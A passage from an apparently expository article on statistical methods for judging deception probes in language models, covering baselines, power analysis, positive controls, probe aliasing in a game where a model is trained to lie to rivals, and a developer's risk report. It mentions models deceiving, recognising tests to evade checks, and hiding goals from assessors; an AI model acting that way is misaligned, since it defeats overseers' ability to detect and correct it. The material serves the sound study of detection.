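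The ceiling is also uncertain. If label errors limit even a perfect detector to 0.95, the hypothetical probe's share rises from a third to a half. Assuming a ceiling of 1 therefore understates a positive share if the true ceiling is lower. A weak text-only classifier underestimates the floor, which makes the share too high. Garg treats the shares for published probes as approximate for these reasons.

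### Choosing the features for the floor

Researchers evaluating a deception probe first have to decide which text to give the simple classifier they compare it with. On Apollo's contrast prompts, a classifier given only the factual statement performs at chance, while one also given the instruction is always right. The first is an appropriate baseline for testing whether the activations contain anything beyond the response, but only the second shows that the probe might be detecting the instruction.

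The text classifier's abilities matter as much as its input. For deciding whether to add a probe to a monitoring system, the right baseline is a capable model that reads the transcripts, as GPT-4o did in Apollo's study. That baseline is too strict for testing the claim that a model represents deception, because GPT-4o may work out who is deceiving whom, and the model under study may represent the same information. A classifier based on word counts is better for testing this claim because it can't do much reasoning, although it will miss subtler cues in the text.

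Garg recommends using a series of increasingly rich text-only baselines when there is no single right choice. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict what kinds of capability a user's request calls for. It compares them with several text-based classifiers, including one that uses sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate language model. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the label right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91–38.64% for the text-based classifiers.

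Misleading wording is a demanding test because a probe that relies on surface cues will give the wrong answer. Deception probes have done less well on such tests. The 2026 position paper *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* tested them on responses that contain falsehoods without any intent to deceive, such as sarcasm or a deceptive line that the model has to translate or recite as an actor. The probes often had high false-positive rates, which a high AUROC on ordinary test data wouldn't have revealed.

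### Probes that score below the floor

A score below the floor doesn't prove that a representation is missing, as another of Garg's cases shows. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Researchers have used probes to test whether the network keeps track of the board.

The Othello network tracked flips, but Garg's first linear probe missed this because it was trained on the wrong labels. The most informed text-only baseline used which player had placed each disc but ignored flips. It predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80, while a linear probe on the network's activations scored 0.74. On that evidence alone, the network might not have tracked flips. When the labels were changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear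 probe scored 0.99 against a baseline of 0.81.

The same case shows how much the floor depends on the declared features. When the features were only the move number and the square's position, the floor for the black-and-white labels was 0.62, and a nonlinear probe with 0.89 accuracy recovered 72% of the headroom. When disc placement was added to the features, the same probe recovered 45%.

A probe can also score below the text-only baseline because the activations have lost some of the simple information while gaining something new. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, accounts for this. The researcher trains one classifier on the simple features and another on the features and activations together, and any improvement must come from the activations. If word counts give an AUROC of 0.85, activations alone 0.83 and both together 0.91, the activations add 0.06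 even though their own score is lower.

In Othello, adding activations to the placement features changed a linear classifier's accuracy by −0.001 for the black-and-white labels and by +0.18 for the relative labels. Conditional probing therefore doesn't help when the probe has the wrong labels. Its gains also depend on the room for improvement. In the meta-analysis experiment, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the shifted data, but the room for improvement also roughly halved, and the gain remained 95% of it.

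## Low scores from a weak probe and from a weak representation

Garg's first linear probe on the Othello network scored low because of its labels, even though the network represented the board. Low scores from deception probes could also reflect a weak probe rather than a weak representation. On trained lies, the *Telling FIBS* probe did much better than Apollo's, which means that much of the earlier shortfall came from Apollo's probe.

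### Representation relative to a reader

In a deterministic model, the input determines every activation. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that a probe can therefore only show how the model has organised information already in the input. If a transcript contains enough evidence to expose a lie, the first layer's activations across all tokens almost certainly contain that evidence too. In this sense the model "represents" everything in the transcript, so the word is useful only if we specify what has to extract the information.

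Xu and colleagues made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Their example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In classical information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code can't use any of it. They therefore define information relative to a class of predictors, V. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates it, the usable information that X provides about Y is

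I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, when the best predictor in V has to guess Y without X, and H(Y | X) is what remains when it has X.

For example, suppose half of a set of responses are deceptive, so the uncertainty about a label without the activations is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives a probability of 0.6 to the correct label every time, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits, so linear probes can use 0.26 bits. If the best small neural network gives a probability of 0.9 from the same activations, the remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits, so small networks can use 0.85 bits. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon mutual information, which doesn't depend on the choice of probe.

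*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* likewise treats a probe's performance as an estimate of accessible information, and doesn't accept a probe's simplicity as enough to justify conclusions from it. Which decoders are relevant depends on the claim. For a monitoring system, they are the probes the operator could realistically train. For claims about what the model itself can use, they are the model's own later layers, which are nonlinear and far more powerful than a linear probe. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use the information.

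### Rival explanations of a low score

A probe may score low because the property is absent, in the sense that no probe of the chosen kind can extract it. The encoding may also be nonlinear. Suppose two entries of an activation are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and a response is deceptive exactly when the entries differ. Every linear direction that uses only these entries then has an AUROC of 0.5, while a small neural network can reach 1.

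A probe may also score low because the information is in a different layer or at a different token, or because the probe had too little training data. Suppose the average honest and deceptive activations are two standard deviations apart, with equal, independent noise in each of 8,192 dimensions. The best direction has an AUROC of 0.92. A mean-difference probe trained on 100 responses of each kind would typically reach only about 0.59, because small errors in 8,192 averages add up to far more than the real difference. With 1,000 of each it would reach about 0.73, and with 10,000 about 0.88. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so real probes need less data than this, but a score that is still rising as the training set grows is weak evidence about the representation.

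Two other causes of a low score are harder to notice. The signal may be strong but present in only a few of the responses, or the probe may have learned a different variable that matched the labels during training.

### A signal in only some of the texts

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) worked out what happens when only some texts carry the signal. They studied social bias with probes that classify texts by gender, race, religion or age, and tested their theory on six open-weight models. Applying the theory to deception is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

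When every sentence contained a marker such as "man" or "woman", the probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. Hai and Li then mixed the marked sentences with neutral ones, so that only 30% had a marker, and gave the neutral sentences random labels. The AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same, so someone who saw only the second set of scores might wrongly conclude that these models represent gender weakly.

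Their purity law gives the highest AUROC that any probe can reach when a share α of the texts carries the signal. The law assumes that marked texts form two normally distributed clusters, one for each label, and that neutral texts lie midway between them. The separation s is the distance between the cluster centres in standard deviations, along the best direction. The law follows from sorting the pairs that make up an AUROC by how many of the two texts carry the signal:

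| Texts in the pair that carry the signal | Share of pairs when α = 30% | Chance of correct ranking, perfect separation | Chance of correct ranking, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9% | 1 | 0.92 |
| One | 42% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 49% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best possible AUROC | | 0.755 | 0.65 |

In general,

best AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The measured scores of 0.67 to 0.73 were somewhat below the limit of 0.755, which Hai and Li attribute to training the probes on a limited sample.

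Under the law's assumptions, this limit applies to every classifier, however flexible, because the texts without the signal contain nothing that would help to rank them. Across 72 settings, AUROC was typically 0.068 lower for a kernel classifier than for the linear probe, and 0.015 lower for a small neural network. With a few hundred texts, the extra flexibility mostly let the probes fit noise.

Deception is probably less symmetrical, because honest responses may all look alike while only some deceptive ones contain a detectable trace of deception. If 30% of the deceptive responses have a perfectly clear trace and the rest look honest, the best possible AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. So an AUROC of 0.65 could mean that the model represents all deception faintly or a minority of cases very clearly. A histogram of the scores would help tell these apart, because the second possibility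 produces a separate group of high scores.

Researchers also can't count the share of deceptive responses that carry a trace the way Hai and Li counted gender markers, because deception has no marker words. Even for gender, the count was misleading, because probes trained on marked sentences could partly separate stereotypically male professions from stereotypically female ones in the "neutral" sentences, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.87. If the labels of neutral texts follow such a stereotype, a probe can exceed the limit without detecting any markers.

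### The smallest signal a test can detect

A study that finds nothing should report its minimum detectable effect, the smallest signal it would usually have found. Hai and Li give an approximate formula for the smallest share of texts that must carry the signal:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

Here n is the number of test texts, half with each label. The value z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false finding, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the desired chance of detecting a real signal. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk and 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842.

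With s = 2 and n = 400, the approximation for weak signals gives α* = 2.05 × 2.487/(2 × 20), or about 13%. Solving the exact condition gives about 14%. So if fewer than about 55 of the 400 texts carry the signal, the test will miss it too often. If only 20 do, the best possible AUROC is 0.526, and the test would miss the signal about three times out of four.

The same calculation can be done in AUROC terms, without assuming anything about s or α. A probe that is guessing has an AUROC with a standard error of

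√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)]

for n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases. With 200 of each, that is 0.029, and multiplying by 2.487 gives 0.072. The smallest AUROC that the test would usually distinguish from guessing is therefore about 0.57. With 50 of each it is 0.64. AgentDecept's 37 deceptive and 295 other runs give about 0.63, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.6 on that benchmark could easily have passed for a guess. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many cases.

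These figures are optimistic because they assume the probe already has the best direction. When Hai and Li trained probes on synthetic data, the signal had to be present in 2 to 2.5 times as many texts as the formula predicts. Cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of one dataset in turn, made the spread of AUROCs under pure guessing 17–31% larger than the formula's standard error. Hai and Li therefore multiply that standard error by 1.4, which raises the 14% in the example to about 20%. Responses that share a scenario raise this figure further.

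Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". The equivalent mistake with a deception probe would be to report that a model doesn't represent deception when the test could not have detected such a representation.

The formula also needs a trustworthy estimate of s, and the naive estimate is badly biased when activations have more dimensions than there are texts. With 768 dimensions, 300 texts and no real difference between the groups, the naive estimate was 3.24, which would imply an AUROC of 0.99. Estimating the difference separately in two halves of the data and combining the results reduced it to 0.50.

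### A positive control below the null

A power calculation shows what an instrument could detect if it works. To test whether it works, the researcher runs a positive control, applying the instrument to a case where the signal is known to be present. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found through this check that one instrument could not have shown that a signal was absent.

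The instrument measures how much of one direction lies in the subspace spanned by others. Reblitz-Richardson built moral directions for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from several datasets with moral content. These directions span a three-dimensional subspace of the model's activations. Any other direction, such as the one that separates refusing from complying, is scored by the length of its projection onto this subspace, from 0 if none of the direction lies in the subspace to 1 if all of it does. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's representation of morality.

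For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and scored it against the rest. At the token just before the model's reply, the scores were between 0.40 and 0.47. The null was a set of random directions with the same covariance as the activations, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.557. The test therefore couldn't distinguish directions that were moral by construction from random ones, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

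This happened because the activations at this token vary in only about 14.7 effective dimensions, by a measure that counts directions according to how much of the variance they hold. Three dimensions make up about a fifth of such a space, so a random direction's projection onto them will have a length of around √(3/14.7) = 0.45, which is in the range of the positive control. The tokens of the request had at least 40 effective dimensions, which lowers the random level to about 0.27 and makes a real signal easier to distinguish. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the token before the reply as invalid for this test and recommends checking the effective dimension before measuring.

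A null can also be too high because one dimension holds most of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of it, so nearly all random directions pointed along that dimension and the null's 95th percentile was 0.92. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread is the main remedy, but it didn't help at the OLMo token, where the null only fell to 0.52.

### Three attempts to read a rejected option

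Sion's study shows that making a null result informative can take a lot of work. It tested whether Gemma 4 31B, just before it answers, represents what would follow from the option it is about to reject. Each prompt described a small graph in which options A and B led through several states to different rewards, and the model replied with one letter. The first probe had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidate labels, and it succeeded only if it picked correctly in both of two related graphs.

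The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from independent guessing. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. Sion had fixed the probe and the criterion in advance, so it was clear that the probe had failed, but not why. The probe compared the activation before the answer with a fixed, out-of-context embedding of each label. Later checks showed that the same kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even states on the chosen path that were printed in the prompt, so the probe was too weak for its 2.0% score to be evidence about the model.

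In the second attempt, Sion replaced the fixed embeddings with activations recorded as the model read each label, and accuracy on pairs rose to 0.69. But the second step had only two states, one on each path, so a probe that could identify the chosen state could find the other by elimination. A control that did this had an accuracy of 0.82. A good score on this task was therefore no evidence that the probe had decoded the rejected path.

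The third design removed this shortcut. Each pair of graphs had the same two possible continuations on the rejected path. One led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and these outcomes were swapped in the second graph. The model's choice, the candidate labels and the activations for those labels were identical in both graphs. A probe that used only these would make the same prediction for both graphs and be right half the time, so any higher accuracy had to come from the activation before the model's answer.

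In the first run of this design, the probe's accuracy on the rejected path was 0.479. Sion didn't count this as evidence of absence, because the probe had also failed a positive control. When the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path among twelve candidates, its accuracy was 0.399, below the required 0.80. After adding 3,000 graphs and using the control to choose a better layer, Sion got 0.886 on this control and 0.756 on a second one, which required reading the continuation of the chosen path. Accuracy on the rejected path was still only 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18).

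This null is much more informative than the first, because the same kind of probe could decode comparable facts about the chosen path. The result makes an accuracy above about 0.56 unlikely for this probe, layer and order of information in the prompt. Sion rightly doesn't claim that the representation is absent. When the rules that differed came before the labels in the prompt, accuracy rose to 0.703, and a probe that used only the labels' activations scored 0.445. So activations can contain usable information about a rejected path, at least when the probe can combine the two sources.

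The study also shows that a null must assume the right success rate for guessing. Sion planned to count a pair as a success only if both answers were right, and assumed that guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. But the correct answer switches within each pair, so a probe that always switches its answer too, without knowing which order is right, gets both right half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the planned test every time. Sion noticed this before running the third design and scored each graph separately instead.

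### Planted signals

A positive control is usually a strong signal, so passing one doesn't show that a test could detect a weak signal. Researchers can check this by planting signals of known strength. For example, they could take 400 honest responses, label half of them "deceptive" at random, and add a small fixed vector to the activations of some or all of that half. They would then run the whole procedure on the altered data, including choosing the layer and training the probe, to see whether it finds the planted signal. If they repeat this 200 times at each strength, the smallest strength that the procedure detects in at least 160 runs is its minimum detectable effect at 80% power. Unlike a formula, this method accounts for the sensitivity lost by training on limited data. However, it only measures sensitivity to the kind of signal planted, so a test with a fixed vector doesn't show whether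 the procedure could detect nonlinear encodings.

To test what models can report about themselves, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models in some runs, left them unchanged in matched runs, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. The answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs.

Two further results make this null result convincing. A model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly in the same test, so the test could detect a successful report. Linear probes on the activations of two models without this fine-tuning detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so these models contained information that they could have reported but did not.

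Ferrara also replaced the usual "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a chosen size. The test limited any advantage over guessing to 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. Continuous scores from that many runs would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the limit is probably this tight because the models gave nearly the same answer every time. The null result applies to only one way of reading the model's report. Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answer never varied, but the confidence it stated in the same replies separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

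The same logic applies to a deception probe. If its AUROC is 0.52 with an interval from 0.46 to 0.58, the study can reasonably exclude an AUROC of 0.60 or more for probes of that kind, but not one of 0.55, whatever the p-value.

### A truth probe that ranks answers in reverse

An AUROC far below 0.5 is a strong signal, because reversing the scores would give an AUROC equally far above 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the choice of training data can produce such a low score even when the truth is fully readable, though people may take the score as a sign that a model has hidden or lost the truth.

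In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Each trial therefore has two labels that a probe might predict:

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants examples of honest behaviour might naturally train a truth probe on ally trials only. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every ally trial. Another researcher training a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore use the same activations and labels, and would get exactly the same probe. No one can tell from the training data, or from held-out ally trials, which of the two variables the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

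On rival trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are opposites. A probe that follows the prescribed answer will therefore give higher scores when the secret bit is 0, which reverses the ranking by truth. Its AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1, because every pair of trials ranked correctly for one label is ranked incorrectly for the other.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards to play this game until it lied to rivals on every trial. Over three training runs, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, so that the truth and the prescribed answer no longer always matched, the AUROC for the truth was 1.000 in all three runs.

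The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. It does show that the bit was readable all along. Flipping the sign of the original probe would not have been an adequate fix, because the flipped probe would rank ally trials in reverse. The mixed probes' directions differed from the original's, with cosine similarities of 0.53–0.59 in four of the trained models.

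A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Simple copying is therefore unlikely in the harder version, and a study that tested only layer 16 would have reported that the bit was absent. However, Jayabahu didn't manage to train a model that lied reliably in this version.

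Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversal. In two other models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The labels don't determine which variable a probe will track, and Jayabahu found no simple rule for predicting it, such as how often the model lies.

Contrast prompts create a similar ambiguity between "the model was told to deceive" and "the model is lying". If the two instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that these labels agree on a share

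½[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. One Llama model lied on 11.8% of such trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5%. The other 21.5% of trials can show which label a probe follows. For a model that obeys both instructions perfectly, the share is 100% and no such trials exist.

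### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers comparing conditions can refit the probe, training a new one for each condition, or freeze it, training it once and applying it unchanged. Jayabahu did both on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, plus a reference version used to train the frozen probe. Jayabahu trained all the probes on ally trials.

On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs for the truth between 0.080 and 1.000. The frozen probe's AUROCs on the same trials were between 0.875 and 1.000, so the refitted probes' low scores don't show that some wordings made the model lose or invert the truth. For one wording the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had been perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. How often the model lied didn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores, since they scored 0.998 and 0.080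 under two wordings where it lied on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials.

A refitted probe sometimes gives better evidence than a frozen one. When Jayabahu applied mixed-trained probes from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred one, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 for one Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000 on the same task. The frozen probe had learned a format that didn't carry over. Reporting both scores protects against either mistake. Freezing also works only within one model or between versions of it whose activations are still comparable, so it can't be used to compare unrelated models.

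A frozen probe can also fail because someone has removed its direction. Researchers often delete a probe's direction from the activations and treat the effect on the model's behaviour as a test of whether the model needed the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion didn't remove the property in small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far. When Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion, accuracy recovered completely. For example, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after retraining in one model, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

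Suppose a model records a property y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. Whether the model's behaviour changes depends on which number its later layers use, so neither a large effect nor a zero effect shows whether the model needed y.

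Jiang therefore repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction until new linear probes were at chance or 100 directions were gone. On two of the tasks, deleting single directions had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the representation seem irrelevant. Removing the full sets of directions showed that it was essential, eliminating 78–98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine out of ten combinations of task and model. Removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

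One exception shows the limits of linear probes. In one training run, Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last of four layers. A new linear probe then scored 0.514, where 0.5 is chance, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Its output depends on that layer, so the information must have survived there in a form the probe missed.

### From checks to verdicts

These checks lead to one of three verdicts on a low score. "Absent above this size for these readers" means the test would usually have found a signal of the stated size with the stated kind of probe, but didn't. "Probe too weak" means the weakness is in some part of the measurement the researcher chose, which could also be the labels, the layer or the training data. "Undetermined" means the evidence fits either of the other two verdicts. Boxo and colleagues' deception probes performed at chance on 1.5-billion-parameter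 models. The verdict on that result would stay undetermined until someone had shown that the models knew the answers and that the same procedure could find a planted signal.

| Check | Result | Verdict on the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The known signal scores no better than the null | Probe too weak |
| Positive control | The known signal scores clearly above the null | Undetermined, because a weaker signal could still escape |
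| Planted signal | The procedure misses a signal of the size that matters | Probe too weak |
| Planted signal | The procedure finds that size at least 80% of the time, and the interval for the real property excludes it | Absent above this size for these readers |
| More data | The score rises well above guessing | Probe too weak |
| More data | The score stays near guessing, its interval excludes the size that matters, and a planted signal of that size is found | Absent above this size for these readers, with a smaller size than before |
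| Richer probe | It scores well on new scenarios and beats the text-only floor | Probe too weak |
| Richer probe | It also scores low | Undetermined, because richer probes need more data |
| Other layer | The property is readable there | Probe too weak, because it used the wrong layer |
| Other layer | Every layer scores low | Undetermined, unless planted signals were found at each layer |
| Frozen probe | It reads the property where the refitted probe doesn't | Probe too weak, because refitting found another variable |
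| Frozen probe | It also scores low | Undetermined, because the format may have changed |

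## What a report of a deception finding should state

Readers can check a verdict such as "absent above this size" only if the study describes the controls, planted signals and intervals behind it. Several recent papers propose rules for what interpretability researchers should disclose. Most of these rules concern controls and assumptions, with less emphasis on the variation between contrast prompts and the recall at a stated threshold, although both numbers matter a great deal for deception probes.

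### Proposed rules for interpretability papers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. It separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. An estimate can vary with the random seed or the dataset. Even the best explanation of the allowed kind can fit badly. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Researchers can also measure one thing and claim another, for example by showing that a linear probe can read a concept from a network and then claiming that the network computes it.

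An interval covers only the variation between seeds and datasets. More ally trials would have narrowed the interval for Jayabahu's truth probe, but no number of them would have shown whether the probe read the secret bit or the prescribed answer. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits in such cases, so a report on this probe should include both.

The claim that a model uses its representation of deception is causal, and it goes further than the claim that a probe can read that representation. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recommends a convention from econometrics for reporting causal claims. Researchers would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and which strategy supports it. They would list the assumptions in a numbered section, with a test, a sensitivity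 analysis or a possible counterexample for each. They would also explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

A report should state the assumptions behind its finding. For instance, studies that delete a probe's direction and observe the model's behaviour assume that the deletion removes all the information about the property. Jiang showed, by refitting probes, that this can be false. If earlier studies had stated the assumption, readers would have known to test it.

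Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits, which are weaker than the proposal. In the first, one coder examined ten papers that the team had picked and found no dedicated section on assumptions, although six papers discussed some assumptions informally. In the second, two coders classified 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details, and again found no such section. An abstract can't show whether the full paper has one, so the result of 0 out of 30 is almost no evidence about the papers.

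The second audit also had a reliability problem. Its coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.26. Depending on how the team resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an argument for the causal claim. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts are sensitive to the coding rules, but their main argument doesn't rely on these counts, because a causal conclusion depends on assumptions however often papers state them.

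Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and involves no causal claims. Lin and Liu answer that these researchers can describe their results without causal words, and then the rule won't apply. Others may think formal disclosure is premature, but the rule doesn't impose any particular causal framework. The worry that authors will paste in boilerplate is harder to dismiss, because the proposed remedy depends on reviewers having the time and knowledge to distinguish real tests from perfunctory checklists.

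### When a failed test means "not established"

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of why the choice of control matters. Eftekharizadeh added a cue to multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the cue internally while writing the explanation.

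In one model, Eftekharizadeh intervened on a direction that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. The intervention had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry in all three random seeds. Many studies would have stopped at that comparison, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which option the expert had named.

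Eftekharizadeh concludes that a positive result should count only to the extent that it exceeds a control that removes the identity of the variable but keeps everything else as similar as possible. Researchers also have to check that both interventions changed the activations by similar amounts. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but its interventions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

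If a finding fails its control, the rule allows only the conclusion "not established", because the model might use the information through another layer or a nonlinear encoding that the intervention didn't affect. This is the right default for a claim about the whole model, and it corresponds to the verdict "undetermined". It would be too cautious as a rule for every negative result, though, because planted signals can sometimes justify the stronger verdict "absent above this size".

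*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has the most specific list for probes. They ask for control tasks, simple probes, causal tests, results for every layer and a clear separation between what a probe can read and what the model uses. They also ask researchers to show that findings are stable across random seeds and data splits. That last check would have missed the main problem with Noël's evaluation-awareness directions, which varied between contrast prompts but hardly at all between data splits. A list for deception probes should explicitly include the contrast prompt.

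### Evidence in a developer's risk report

Developers have begun to publish much broader claims about whether their models might deceive or act against people's interests. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expresses likelihood in words in its main claims. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely. Four supporting claims call it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an alignment assessment.

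Readers can't combine lines of evidence without knowing how they might fail together. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they fail in the same cases, such as whenever the model recognises a test, both will miss it 20% of the time, and the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, which could defeat several checks at once, may be more common than it believes.

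The evaluation group METR examined this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this to the models' limited capabilities more than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

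A report should include evidence of how the assessment performs when something is wrong, which a positive control provides for a probe. Suppose an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who starts out undecided should then move only from 50% to about 54% confidence that the risk is low. If the assessment concluded "low risk" only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the same conclusion should raise the reader's confidence to about 90%. The wording is the same in both cases, so readers need evidence of the method's performance to interpret the conclusion. One way to get this evidence is to have another team train a model to hide a goal, then run the whole assessment on that model without telling the assessors.

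Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR says there were no redactions and that none of its conclusions changed. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

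Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing auditing before there is enough evidence to audit. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Findings from model internals could be at least a partial exception, because an outside team can recompute standard quantities such as an AUROC, a false-positive rate and a minimum detectable effect, provided the developer discloses the data and the threshold.

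### A model report for an invented probe

Suppose a team builds nine versions of a deception probe, each from an unrelated contrast prompt, and tests them all on the same 260 deceptive and 260 honest responses. The mean AUROC is 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across the versions. The choice of responses adds a standard error of 0.014, which affects all nine versions together.

The error from the choice of prompts shrinks with the number of prompts, to 0.06/√9 = 0.02. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the standard error of the mean is

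√(0.02² + 0.014²) = 0.0244

and the 95% interval is 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.0244, or about 0.85 to 0.95. With unlimited responses it would still run from 0.86 to 0.94. With 36 prompts and the original responses, it would run from 0.87 to 0.93.

This interval is for the average over prompts like these nine. A team that repeats the study with a single new prompt will see much more variation, because the full standard deviation of 0.06 applies, and could plausibly get a result as low as 0.77. A paper should give both ranges, since readers will otherwise treat an ordinary single-prompt result of 0.80 as a failed replication.

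| Quantity | Value or range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | Nine prompts, 520 responses |
| AUROC with one new prompt | 0.77 to 1 | Spread across the nine prompts |
| Text floor | 0.80–0.89 | Classifier that sees only the words of the response |
| AUROC if the labels were right | 0.86–0.94 | Audit in which 10% of labelled lies were honest |
| Recall at the working threshold | 25–36% | 78 of 260 deceptive responses |
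| False-positive rate at that threshold | 0.3–2.9% | 3 of 300 new honest responses |
| Minimum detectable AUROC | 0.56–0.59 | Sample size, with and without Hai and Li's adjustment |

The recall and the false-positive rate describe the one version of the probe that the team would deploy, which it chose before the test. The mean AUROC describes the method in general, so the paper has to state whether each figure describes that version or the method.

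The team shouldn't include the text floor or the label errors in the main interval. The floor affects how to interpret the AUROC, not whether it is accurate. The probe may really rank 90% of pairs correctly but do so mostly by detecting wording. It would then be wrong to interpret the AUROC as a measure of how well the probe detects deception.

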